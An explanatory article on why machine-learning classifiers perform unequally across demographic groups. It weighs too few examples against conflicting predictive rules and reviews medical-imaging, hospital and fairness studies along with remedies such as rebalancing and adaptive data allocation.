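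Chen and colleagues then looked for groups of people for whom the available features might be inadequate. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the false negative rate was 41.2% for women and 15.7% for men. In all other jobs, it was 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. They suggest that more detailed job categories could reduce the gap between women and men in executive and managerial jobs.

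An intensive-care study used notes on 25,879 patients to predict deaths in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at about 3%, had the lowest error rate. Patients in the "Other" category had the highest. Hispanic patients also had the lowest death rate, 10.3%, and "Other" patients the highest, 18.4%, which may explain part of the difference in error. But Black patients had a very different error rate from Hispanic patients despite a similar death rate of 10.9%.

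Some gaps between ethnic groups shrank with more data. But among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for the "Other" category, and the fitted curves suggested that more data would not help. Chen and colleagues recommend adding features for these patients, such as laboratory results and more detailed medical histories.

Their third study predicted ratings from 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them about books by women. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted floors were nearly equal, 0.0013 and 0.0011, so Chen and colleagues concluded that noise contributed little to the gap. But floors this low would mean that, with enough data, a model could predict ratings to within a few hundredths of a star. That is hard to believe, so the curves are probably poor evidence of the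 true floors.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. With a linear regression, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. They concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap.

Conflicting predictive rules may better explain part of this result. The final mix had about as many reviews of women's books as the full training set but thousands fewer of men's, yet the error for women's books was far lower than the best reported for the random forest on the full data. Removing reviews of men's books may have helped by giving women's books more weight. We can't be sure, because the model also changed from a random forest to a linear regression.

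Extrapolation can even be wrong about which group will have the higher error. A rescaled version of an example in their supplement has errors of 1/n² + 0.01 for one group and 0.5/n for the other, with n in hundreds of examples. At 1,000 examples the errors are 2% and 5%, but at 10,000 they are 1.01% and 0.5%. Real learning curves may not follow a power law. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, contains more irregularly shaped curves than earlier work suggested, including some in which error rises as data are added.

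### Testing independence given the features

One can test for conflicting predictive rules by checking whether the outcome still depends on group membership once the features are known. If two groups have the same rule, it does not, even if their sizes are unequal. The test uses only people's features, groups and outcomes, so it doesn't require examining a classifier's errors.

When the features take only a few distinct values, the test is easy because one can compare the groups' outcome rates at each value. With continuous features, hardly any two people are exactly alike. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can then work without further assumptions. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at 5% for every distribution in which outcome and group are independent given the features, it has at most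 a 5% chance of detecting any particular dependence. Practical tests therefore make assumptions, such as that a model can predict the outcome from the features reasonably well.

Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts the outcome and group membership separately from the features, multiplies each person's two prediction errors, and averages the products. The average should be close to zero if outcome and group are independent given the features. The test works well if one group has higher outcome rates at every feature value. But in the binary-feature example with equal groups, the average product is −0.15 at X=1 and +0.15 at X=0, so the differences between the rules cancel out and the overall average is zero. The test would therefore miss a conflict that lowers B's accuracy by 40 points.

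A more flexible approach is to train models with and without group membership and compare their predictions on new data. If including group membership improves the predictions, the outcome depends on it. If the predictions don't improve, there may still be a difference that the model had too few examples to learn.

Dependence doesn't establish conflict either, because different rules can give the same predictions. The rules may also differ because of biased labels or unmeasured variables.

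### Matching groups before comparing performance

Groups may have different error rates because one contains more people who are hard to classify. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when matching groups on features, outcomes or risk scores accounts for such a difference. A disaggregated evaluation measures performance separately for each group.

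To match on features, they weight each person in the whole population in proportion to the probability that someone with those features belongs to the group. They then compare the weighted population's performance with the group's. In the thieves example, the weighted population has the same mix of professionals and amateurs as group 2 and the same true positive rate, 47%. The difference in features therefore explains the whole equal opportunity gap. In the binary-feature example, the groups already have the same features, so matching doesn't change the 60-point accuracy gap.

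Matching on features always removes the gap if the groups share a predictive rule and the classifier ignores group membership, even if the classifier is bad. Suppose a classifier does badly on features that are common in B and rare in A because its training data had few such examples. A's few members with those features get equally bad predictions, so the gap disappears after matching, even though more data from B would have reduced the original gap. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish errors due to underrepresentation from those that even the best model would make.

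Matching on outcomes can explain a gap even when the groups' predictive rules conflict. It does so if people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in both groups and the classifier ignores group membership. In the earlier disease example, the sign appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, and half of A and 10% of B are ill. If a classifier diagnoses everyone with the sign, 80% of its positive diagnoses are correct in A but only 31% in B. Giving A the same disease rate as B lowers A's figure to 31% too, which removes the gap. But at the groups' actual disease rates the rules conflict, because most people with the sign are ill in A and healthy in B.

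With group membership as an input, the best classifier instead diagnoses people with the sign in group A and nobody in group B. The true positive rate is then 80% in A and zero in B, a gap that matching on outcomes cannot explain.

Matching people on risk scores can in principle explain a gap in error rates between groups, if the scores give each person's correct probability for their group and the groups' scores overlap. Two people with a 30% risk are then equally likely to be misclassified, whichever group they belong to, and any remaining gap reflects how many people in each group have uncertain outcomes. A poorly fitted model can also pass this test, because a score that lumps together people with very different risks can still be correct on average in every group.

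Pfohl and colleagues applied their method to California census survey data. When they predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, features explained much of the differences between racial and ethnic groups, and adding group membership improved predictions only slightly. When they predicted enrollment in public health insurance, features generally did not explain the differences, and adding group membership helped nearly every group. This suggests that the groups' predictive rules differ more for insurance than for income.

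The smallest group in the income data, with 8,910 of about 950,000 people, had inaccurate risk scores. Adding group membership as a feature did not correct them, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have fitted this group poorly because it made up so little of the data. Separate training can therefore help a small group that has thousands of examples. In preliminary experiments by Chen and colleagues, however, it raised error in both groups, which they attributed to the smaller samples.

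The weighted comparison can understate how much a large group differs from the others, because the population includes the group itself. If B supplies 10% of the data in the binary-feature example, overall accuracy is 84%. A is only 6 points above that and B is 54 points below it, although A and B differ by 60 points.

All forms of matching require comparable people in each group. Tripathi and colleagues matched patients by their estimated probability of belonging to a group given their features. They failed to find a match for 2.8% of Black patients and 69% of women, partly because some operations are specific to one sex. Matching changed the performance gaps considerably, but not in a consistent direction. Pfohl and colleagues show that when features identify the group almost perfectly, matching on those features appears to explain any gap, whether or not the groups' predictive rules differ.

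### Expected results for each test

The table assumes that the classifier does not receive group membership and that the test set is large enough to measure the gap reliably.

| Test | Too few examples, shared rule | Conflicting rules | Other causes or problems that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsample the larger group | Smaller group does not improve | Smaller group may improve while the larger one gets worse | Simple model class, training stopped too soon, loss of data |
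| Train separate classifiers | Smaller group usually gets worse | Groups with enough data improve | Simple model class, smaller samples |
| Replace one group's examples at a fixed sample size | Little change | Error rises with the other group's share | Different features or noise |
| Extrapolate learning curves | Gap shrinks | Gap levels off | Noise, base rates, irregular curves |
| Test independence given the features | Independent | Dependent | Biased labels, unmeasured variables, differences that cancel out |
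| Match on features | Gap disappears | Gap usually remains | Little overlap between groups |
| Match on outcomes | Gap may disappear or remain | Gap may disappear or remain | Different features among people with the same outcome |
| Match on risk scores | Gap may disappear or remain | Gap usually remains | Inaccurate or uninformative scores |

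## What happens when a group's share is changed in real data

Researchers can test how much a classifier's performance on a group depends on that group's own data by swapping its examples for another group's while keeping the training set the same size. Rolf and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that classifiers needed some groups' own examples to work well for them, but worked almost as well for other groups with examples from any group. Medical imaging researchers have run many similar experiments, mostly comparing women and men, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

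### The 2020 chest X-ray experiment

Much of the later work responds to an early result in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize 14 diseases in the NIH collection of chest X-rays, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images coming from women. They kept the total number of images fixed, and women and men had equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and measured the AUROC separately for each sex.

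Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, its AUROC, averaged over all the diseases, was still significantly lower than with balanced data. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert.

Balanced training worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone, so replacing half of the men's images with women's images did not measurably worsen predictions for men. It should have worsened them if the sexes' predictive rules conflicted and the network could not tell women from men. But Jones and Glocker found that networks can recognize sex from chest X-rays almost perfectly, so a network could learn a separate rule for each sex and need only enough images of both. The experiment therefore shows that a sex's own images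 matter, but it does not show whether the rules conflict.

### Gaps that remain at every share

A group's accuracy can depend on its share of the training data even if a gap between the groups remains at every share. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found both effects when they reanalyzed the same two collections. Some patients in the NIH collection had 184 X-rays and others had one, so a few people could dominate the training data. Weng and colleagues therefore used one image per patient, preferring images that showed a disease. They trained a separate classifier for each disease on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women.

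Changing the share of women in the training data affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but did not explain the performance gaps between men and women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), classifiers had a higher AUROC for men than for women in the NIH data, even when trained only on images of women. In CheXpert, AUROC was higher for women at every share. A fixed anatomical difference between the sexes should not favor men in one dataset and women in the other.

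Weng and colleagues also tested one anatomical explanation, that breast tissue hides parts of the lungs. They cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, accept that these results challenge the anatomical explanation, although breast shadows do make some X-rays harder for human radiologists to read. Ferrante was one of the researchers behind the 2020 experiment.

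Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax classifiers on balanced data from each collection and tested them on both. A large gap between women and men appeared only in the NIH test images, whichever collection the classifier was trained on. This suggests that the gap comes from something about the NIH images or their labels, which changing each group's share of the training data would not remove.

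Chest drains are one possible explanation. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube, which is visible on later X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that classifiers were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a drain, and more likely to give a false alarm for patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If more men than women with the disease had drains in one collection, and fewer in the other, the gap could reverse as it did. Label errors are another possible explanation. Performance rose considerably when Weng and colleagues preferentially selected images labelled as diseased, which suggests that many images labelled "no finding" do show a disease.

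### Better results from the other group's data

Sometimes a classifier works better for a group when all the training data come from the other group. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained networks to outline organs in abdominal CT scans, which means classifying every point in the scan. For each of two collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, they trained one network on women and another on the same number of men. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of the volumes inside each outline. The table shows how each sex's score changed when the network was trained on the other sex instead.

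| Collection | Organ | Women's scans, trained on men | Men's scans, trained on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator | Right kidney | +3.6% | −5.9% |
| | Left kidney | +2.5% | −6.2% |
| | Liver | +1.6% | −0.7% |
| | Pancreas | +4.2% | −2.8% |
| AMOS | Right kidney | +0.3% | −0.1% |
| | Left kidney | +1.3% | −0.4% |
| | Liver | −2.6% | −0.2% |
| | Pancreas | +1.4% | −1.6% |

Not all of these differences are statistically significant, but the improvement for women's left kidneys in AMOS is. In both collections, the network also outlined the left kidney better in people under 50 when it was trained only on people over 70.

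Čevora and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training images matters more than whose images they are. In TotalSegmentator, men's kidney volumes had a standard deviation of 80 mL, compared with 69 mL for women's. Linear regression shows why variety could help. If two groups share a rule and a model learns d weights from n examples of group A, its extra squared error for group B is about

v · (d/n) · (V_B / V_A)

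where v is the noise variance and V_A and V_B are the variances of the features. With standard deviations of 80 and 69, training on the more varied group would make B's extra error about a quarter lower than training on B itself. The explanation is still tentative, because the researchers could not fully match the scanners and hospitals of the two groups.

The effect of group share also depends on the model. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) varied the proportion of women in the brain scans used to train models to detect Alzheimer's disease. The proportion had no significant effect on a logistic regression. It had more effect on a neural network, which was less accurate overall. When the network predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would get worse, it was more accurate for both women and men if more of the training scans came from women.

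### How small a share can be enough

In some data, a classifier needs only a few examples from a group to work about as well on that group as on a much larger one. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained networks on 3,528 images of skin lesions, half of them malignant, with seven mixes of women and men. An ordinary network did better on men when men supplied 75% or more of the images. It did about equally well on both sexes when women supplied 95%, so roughly 180 images of men were enough to prevent a gap. It did better on women only when the training data contained no men. These comparisons rest on five repetitions, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

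For age, by contrast, the networks did best on younger patients whether the training images came mostly from younger patients, from an even mix of ages, or mostly from older patients. The youngest group, aged 50 or under, supplied only 5% of the mostly older set. The three training sets also differed in size, from 2,348 to 4,740 images, so this part of the study does not isolate the effect of group share. But the difference in size cannot explain why the same age group did best every time. Lesions may be harder to classify in older patients.

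### Sensitivity to group share in four data sets

Separate studies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why some groups are more sensitive than others, so Alloula and colleagues compared many groupings within each of four data sets. These were handwritten digits, which the model classified as even or odd; chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection; images of skin lesions from HAM10000; and online comments, which the model classified as toxic or not. They divided each data set in two in several ways, for example by patients' sex, the angle of the X-ray, or whether a comment mentioned religion.

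Alloula and colleagues first trained a network on a random part of the data. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on data sets of fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates. The slope is the change in balanced accuracy as the share rises from 0% to 100%.

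The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14 (14 percentage points). The next table shows their averages over the two groups in each pair.

| Data | Groups | Base rates | Change when fine-tuning the whole network | Change when fine-tuning only the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | White / non-white | 17% / 25% | −0.3 points | −0.2 points |
| | Women / men | 20% / 25% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | Under 60 / over 60 | 16% / 28% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
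| | Portable / fixed scanner | 35% / 11% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Side / front view | 16% / 26% | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions | Men / women | 11% / 22% | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Two sets of source collections | 23% / 13% | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments | Posted before / after 2017 | 11% / 11% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| | Sexual orientation not mentioned / mentioned | 11% / 26% | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Random divisions of the same data gave changes of up to one point in either direction, so this measure can't distinguish the effects of sex, race and age in the chest X-rays from chance. The source of a skin image mattered much more than the patient's sex.

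The result for sex seems to contradict the 2020 experiment, which also used chest X-rays. One likely reason is that Alloula and colleagues trained their networks on 33,237 X-rays of both sexes before varying the shares, so even a network fine-tuned on no women had already been trained on X-rays of many women. The networks in the 2020 experiment had previously been trained only on everyday photographs. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks on the varied mixes without the earlier X-ray training, the loss was about ten times as sensitive to group share as when they fine-tuned only the last layer. The results may also differ because Alloula and colleagues studied only one condition, fluid around the lungs, and Weng and colleagues had found that the effect of share differs between diseases.

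The first few examples from a group also tend to matter most. The loss changed about twice as steeply between shares of 0% and 10%, and between 90% and 100%, as over the whole range. An experiment that raises a group's share from 0% to 100% will therefore show a larger effect than one that raises it from 30% to 50%. Fine-tuning on fewer images made the networks slightly more sensitive to the group's share, which is consistent with estimation error being part of the cause.

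### Three explanations that failed

Alloula and colleagues tested three common ideas about when a larger share helps a group more: when the group was rare in the first stage of training, when the network initially did badly on it, and when it had few positive examples. None of these predicted the benefit consistently.

A group's rarity in the first stage had no significant correlation with its sensitivity in any of the three real data sets. Groups that started with low accuracy tended to benefit more in the comments (correlation 0.93) and the chest X-rays (0.52), but the correlation was only 0.06 in the skin images. An imbalance between positive and negative examples was strongly related to sensitivity in the comments but not in the other two data sets.

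These ideas are therefore sometimes right but unreliable. The tests are also small, with 10 to 22 groups per data set, and many groups overlap because the same patients are grouped by sex, by age and by race.

### The latent separation hypothesis

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer makes the prediction from that list. In their latent separation hypothesis, Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data affects performance on that group more when the groups' representations are further apart among cases with the same outcome. If ill women and ill men have similar representations, and healthy women and healthy men do too, the last layer can learn to make predictions for both sexes from data on either one.

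They measure separation by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Their theorem concerns two models with the same fixed representation, whose last layers learned from data that differ only in group shares. Suppose that, for each outcome, the distance between the groups' representations is at most ε. Then for either group

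|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

where both accuracies are balanced accuracies on the same test distribution.

A last layer classifies some region of representations as positive. Among ill people, the fraction of any one group whose representations fall in that region is within ε of the fraction for all ill people, and the same holds for healthy people. Under each model, a group's accuracy is therefore within ε of the overall accuracy. Between two models, a group's accuracy can change by at most 2ε more than the overall accuracy does. If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by half a point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 6.5 points.

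The theorem guarantees that groups with similar representations will respond in nearly the same way. Because it gives only an upper limit, groups with different representations may or may not be sensitive to their shares.

### What separation implies about conflict

The hypothesis is closely related to conflict between predictive rules. By Bayes' rule, a group's predictive rule on a representation depends only on its base rate and on how common that representation is among its positive and negative members. Groups with zero separation and equal base rates therefore share one predictive rule on that representation, and by Ma and colleagues' formula, changing their shares cannot change the pooled probability. Red and green digits nearly met both conditions, with base rates of 50% and similar representations. This fits the earlier finding that the network could handle a new ink color without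 examples of it. Low and high digits also had equal base rates but were about twice as far apart, and the network did need examples of them.

Equal base rates are essential. In the earlier disease example, where B differs from A only in having fewer ill people, the separation is zero but the rules conflict. The best pooled classifier diagnoses everyone who has the sign until B supplies three quarters of the data. Beyond that, it diagnoses nobody, and balanced accuracy falls from 80% to 50% in both groups. This is consistent with the theorem because overall accuracy also falls by 30 points. In Alloula and colleagues' real data, overall accuracy hardly changed with the shares, although many of the base rates differed.

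Groups can also be separated without conflicting. In the thieves example, 99% of the reoffenders in group 1 are professionals, compared with 47% in group 2, so the separation is at least 0.52. Yet both groups follow the same rule, and the best classifier is the same at every group share. A large separation is therefore a reason to test for conflict, but not evidence of it.

A small separation can also be misleading, because it indicates only that the groups share a rule on the features the representation retains. If a network was trained mostly on men, its representation might omit a sign that matters only in women. Men and women could then appear to share a rule at the last layer even though their rules conflict in the original images, and fine-tuning that layer on more women could not recover the missing sign.

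### Evidence for the hypothesis

In all three real data sets, the classifier's performance on a group depended more on the group's share of the data when the groups were further apart. Chest X-rays taken from different angles or with different scanners were further apart than X-rays of patients of different sexes or races. The correlation also held when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch, though it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93.

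The theorem uses the distance between the groups' full distributions of representations. Alloula and colleagues instead calculated a distance for each number in the representation and averaged the results, which can greatly understate the full distance. Suppose a representation has 1,024 independent, normally distributed numbers, and two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each. The average distance is only 0.04, but the distance between the full distributions is 0.89. Small samples, by contrast, make the groups look further apart than they are. The measured values can still rank groupings by their likely sensitivity, but they don't provide a guaranteed limit on it.

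Alloula and colleagues also tried to reduce the separation directly by penalizing it during the first stage of training. The measured separation fell by 13%, and the average effect of a group's share on its accuracy fell from one point to zero. This supports a causal role for the separation, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a network that has learned less about the disease may be less sensitive to a group's share for that reason alone.

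Alloula and colleagues ran a more practical test on two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. CheXagent learned from images paired with text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 from images alone. They measured how separated groups of MIMIC patients were in each model, then trained a new last layer on 16,000 X-rays with varying group shares. Groups that differed in how the X-ray was taken were the most separated, followed by groups that differed in age, ethnicity and sex.

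As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the data by type of scan or viewing angle raised the groups' average accuracy by about three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital adapting such a model could therefore measure separation before deciding which images to collect. It would still need to choose the groups carefully, because comparing white patients with everyone else, for instance, could hide large differences among the other patients.

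### When one group's cases are harder

Even when group share matters, equal shares may not be best. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, studied this with artificial data on two groups, called men and women. In one version, they made the women's cases harder by randomly flipping up to half of the women's training labels. With no flipped labels, a 50–50 mix gave the smallest accuracy gap. As they flipped more labels, the mix with the smallest gap contained a larger share of women.

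Flipping fewer than half of the labels at random does not change which outcome is more likely for anyone, so it creates no conflict between the best predictions. Instead, the network needs more examples to learn the correct pattern despite the errors. Rolf and colleagues' scaling law gives a similar result. Suppose two groups make up equal parts of the population, the part of each group's error that depends on its own number of examples, n_g, is σ²/n_g, and σ² is four times as large for women as for men. These parts are equal when women supply 80% of the data, but the average error is lowest when they supply 67%. In Claucich and colleagues' simulations, the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy, but this calculation suggests that this is not a general rule.

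In their other version, the groups' rules conflicted because they rotated the boundary between healthy and ill women by up to 45 degrees and left the men's boundary horizontal. They also trained with a penalty that favors rules using few features, which made the men's boundary easier to learn than the women's. With this penalty, a mix with 60% women gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy for women than a balanced mix.

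The best training mix of men and women was also unequal in two real datasets. Networks trained on balanced data to recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs did worse on men. Raising men's share to 80% cut the accuracy gap by 3.4 percentage points and slightly raised overall accuracy. For detecting cloudy areas of the lungs in CheXpert's chest X-rays, the best mix was 60% women and 40% men, although the gap was already small with balanced training data.

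Claucich and colleagues define the harder group as the one with lower accuracy in balanced data. This definition doesn't distinguish between possible causes of the lower accuracy, such as noise, a conflict between rules or more varied cases, and more examples would help with only some of these. They acknowledge that unequal variety in the samples could also affect their measure of difficulty.

### Balancing that changes little

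University data also give reason not to assume that imbalance is the cause. In *Assessing the Fairness of Course Success Prediction Models*, Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023) used four types of model to predict who would succeed in three IT courses at an Australian university. No model treated demographic groups equally in all three courses. They then retrained the models on three kinds of balanced data and found that balancing the groups, and even the outcomes, was not enough to ensure fairness. They caution against "blindly" blaming unequal group sizes, because the disparity may persist after balancing. The study does not identify the cause, which could also be differences in base rates or noise.

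In practice, developers usually add data rather than replace one group's examples with another's, and the new data often come from a different source. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used data from 12 US hospitals, training models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and then adding 1,000 from another. Adding data that raised an ethnic group's share did not reliably raise accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding patients from any other hospital improved accuracy for white and Black patients but generally lowered it for patients in the "Other" category.

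Finding no relationship is weak evidence that none exists, because each test set had only 400 patients. If 40 of them belong to a group and the model classifies 90% of those correctly, the margin of error for the group's accuracy is about nine percentage points. Tan and colleagues found a much clearer relationship between accuracy and mean discrepancy, the difference between the fraction of a group that a model predicts to be positive and the fraction that is positive. Groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions, since a model that predicts 30% positives in a group where 10% are positive must be wrong about at least 20% of its members. Still, it suggests a reason why adding data can reduce accuracy. Patients from a hospital with a very different base rate can shift the model's predictions in the wrong direction, even if they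 belong to the group that the developer wants to help.

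## Which remedies fit which source

Developers can respond to a performance gap between groups by changing the mix of training data, the training objective, the model or the features. Some of these remedies help when a group has too few examples, and others help when the groups' predictive rules conflict.

### Resampling, reweighting and synthetic examples

If a group has too few examples, the most direct remedy is to collect more. Developers who can't often repeat the group's existing examples (resampling), give them more weight in the loss (reweighting) or generate artificial ones. None of these methods gives the classifier independent information about the group. If each group has its own regression, for instance, adding 19 copies of each of group B's 50 examples would leave B's fitted weights unchanged. Ma and colleagues add that synthetic examples may help more if the generator learned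 from outside data.

All three methods change the mix of the training data. Changing each group's share of the data alters predictions only where the groups' predictive rules differ, but changing the groups' base rates can alter predictions even where the rules are the same.

Suppose A has a higher base rate than B, and developers add positive examples from B until the two rates are equal. This multiplies the number of B's positives by the odds ratio R, which is A's odds of a positive outcome divided by B's. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, R is 4. Write b(x) for the fraction of positives with features x who belong to B. The number of negatives at x stays the same, so

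new odds at x = old odds at x · [1 + (R − 1) · b(x)]

When half of the positives belong to B, the odds rise by a factor of 2.5. A pooled probability of 30% becomes 52%, which changes the prediction from negative to positive.

Ma and colleagues use this formula to prove a lower bound on the equal opportunity gap that unequal base rates create. The conditions resemble those of their theorem on group size. Just below the cut-off, B's fraction of the positives must exceed its overall fraction, b_B, by at least k. The density of positive people there must be at least d, and A's true positive rate must still be at least as high as B's after balancing. Then

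equal opportunity gap ≥ [k · d / (b_A · b_B)] · log(1 + (R − 1) · (b_B + k))

and equalizing the base rates reduces the gap by at least this amount. For example, if A supplies 80% of the data and the base rates are again 50% and 20%, B has about 9% of the positives. With k = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the bound is 15 percentage points. In the smallest case that the conditions allow, balancing switches the predictions for 20% of B's positive members and 5% of A's.

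However, the balanced data overstate B's probabilities. In the earlier disease example, half of A and 10% of B are ill, and a sign appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. If B makes up 90% of the data, the best pooled classifier diagnoses nobody. Equalizing the base rates makes it diagnose everyone with the sign. It then finds 80% of the ill in both groups, but accuracy for B falls from 90% to 80%, and most of the diagnoses in B are wrong. This may be worthwhile if missing a case is much worse than a false alarm.

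### Full balancing and adaptive allocation

Ma and colleagues also study full balancing, which enlarges every cell to the size of the largest. They analyze it as three steps: equalizing the base rates, equalizing the group sizes, and raising the shared base rate to one half. The last step multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so with unlimited data and a flexible model, lowering the classifier's cut-off would have the same effect without synthetic examples.

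Full balancing can leave a gap because positive members of the two groups may still have different features. Ma and colleagues therefore propose adaptive allocation, which starts with no added examples and tries changing the number in one cell at a time. For each option, it retrains the classifier and tests it on held-out real examples. It then chooses the option with the smallest equal opportunity gap among those that keep the accuracy loss within a set limit. It stops when no option narrows the gap enough.

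They tested this in a simulation with 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives from A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives from B. One of their generators, SMOTE, creates examples by interpolating between similar real ones.

| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balancing by reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
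| Adaptive allocation by reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| Adaptive allocation with SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

The test data contained equal numbers of examples from all four cells, which favors balanced training. The accuracy gains would therefore probably be smaller in the original population. SMOTE's advantage over reweighting may come from the simulation's extreme feature values, since interpolation pulls outliers toward more typical examples.

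Ma and colleagues used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending and compared the results for men and women. Over 100 random splits, full balancing reduced the average equal opportunity gap, and adaptive allocation reduced it further. When they then set separate cut-offs for men and women to keep the gap within various limits, full balancing sometimes gave worse predictions than unbalanced training, while adaptive allocation improved on full balancing. Because the positive outcome is reoffending, raising women's true positive rate means labelling more women as likely to reoffend, probably including more who would not.

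These methods became unstable in the simulations when a cell had very few real examples. Adaptive allocation also needs enough positive cases from each group to measure the gap reliably.

### When balancing fails

Developers often balance data across combinations of group and outcome so that a classifier won't use signs of group membership to predict the outcome. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, determine when this works. They reweight the data to make group and outcome independent, and ask whether the resulting classifier stays accurate when the relationship between the two changes.

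They divide the features into those with causal links to the outcome only, to the group only, and to both. Balancing is sufficient under two conditions:

- Among people with the same outcome, the outcome-only features have the same distribution in every group.
- Within each group, the other features carry no information about the outcome or the outcome-only features.

In one experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as low (label 0) or high (label 1). The label determined the digit's shape, and the group determined the color of some added noise. Both conditions held. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 38% to 84%.

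Balancing fails if the label also affects the color, as in this causal graph:

- hidden factor → label
- hidden factor → group
- label → shape
- label → color ← group

The noise is red if label and group are both 0, and blue otherwise. This violates the second condition, because in group 0 the color reveals the label. Suppose the digits are so unclear that their shape indicates the correct label only 60% of the time, and each of the four combinations of label and group makes up a quarter of the data. Among the blue images whose shape suggests label 0, those with label 1 come from two combinations and make up 20% of all the data (50% times 40%), while those with label 0 come from one and make up 15% (25% times 60%). The best pooled classifier therefore predicts label 1 for every blue image, even when its shape suggests label 0.

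This classifier is right about all of group 0 but only half of group 1, where it misclassifies every image whose label is 0. A separate classifier for group 1 would predict from shape and be right 60% of the time. The rules conflict because a blue image whose shape suggests 0 always has label 1 in group 0, but only 40% of the time in group 1.

Schrouff and colleagues trained networks on balanced images of this kind. The networks were 90% accurate on similar images but 67% accurate on test images without the entanglement, with accuracy close to zero in the worst-served group. Accuracy for that group improved markedly when the training added a moderate penalty for predictions that depend on group among images with the same label.

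Balancing can also interfere with such penalties. If the features cause the outcome, reweighting by group and outcome can link useful features to group when they were originally unrelated. A penalty that removes group information then removes useful information too. In an experiment with product reviews, models trained with a penalty on the original data were generally more accurate than those trained with a similar penalty on balanced data.

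The causal graph is usually unknown for real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing CelebA raised accuracy at detecting blond hair in the worst-served group from 31% to 67%, still below the overall accuracy of 84%. Pretraining raised the worst group's accuracy to 73%. They suspect, based on indirect evidence from further tests, that another attribute related to both hair color and gender is responsible for the remaining gap.

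### Adding data from other hospitals

Data from another source may follow a different predictive rule, even for members of the same group. In the intensive-care study, raising an ethnic group's share of the data did not reliably help that group. Tan and colleagues also tried adding only patients from that group, and choosing hospitals whose patients most resembled those in the test data. Neither the number of patients added nor their similarity to the test patients predicted the improvement.

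The next table shows the average change in accuracy for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital. Calibration here means adjusting the predicted probabilities afterwards to match observed outcome rates in another 200 patients.

| Group | Calibration | Best hospital | Median hospital | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 points | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
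| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a good source matters more than calibration, and that combining the two works best. The table clearly supports combining them only for white patients. For Black patients and those in the "Other" category, calibration made the worst case worse. The results for the best hospital are also somewhat inflated, because picking the highest of several noisy results favors lucky ones.

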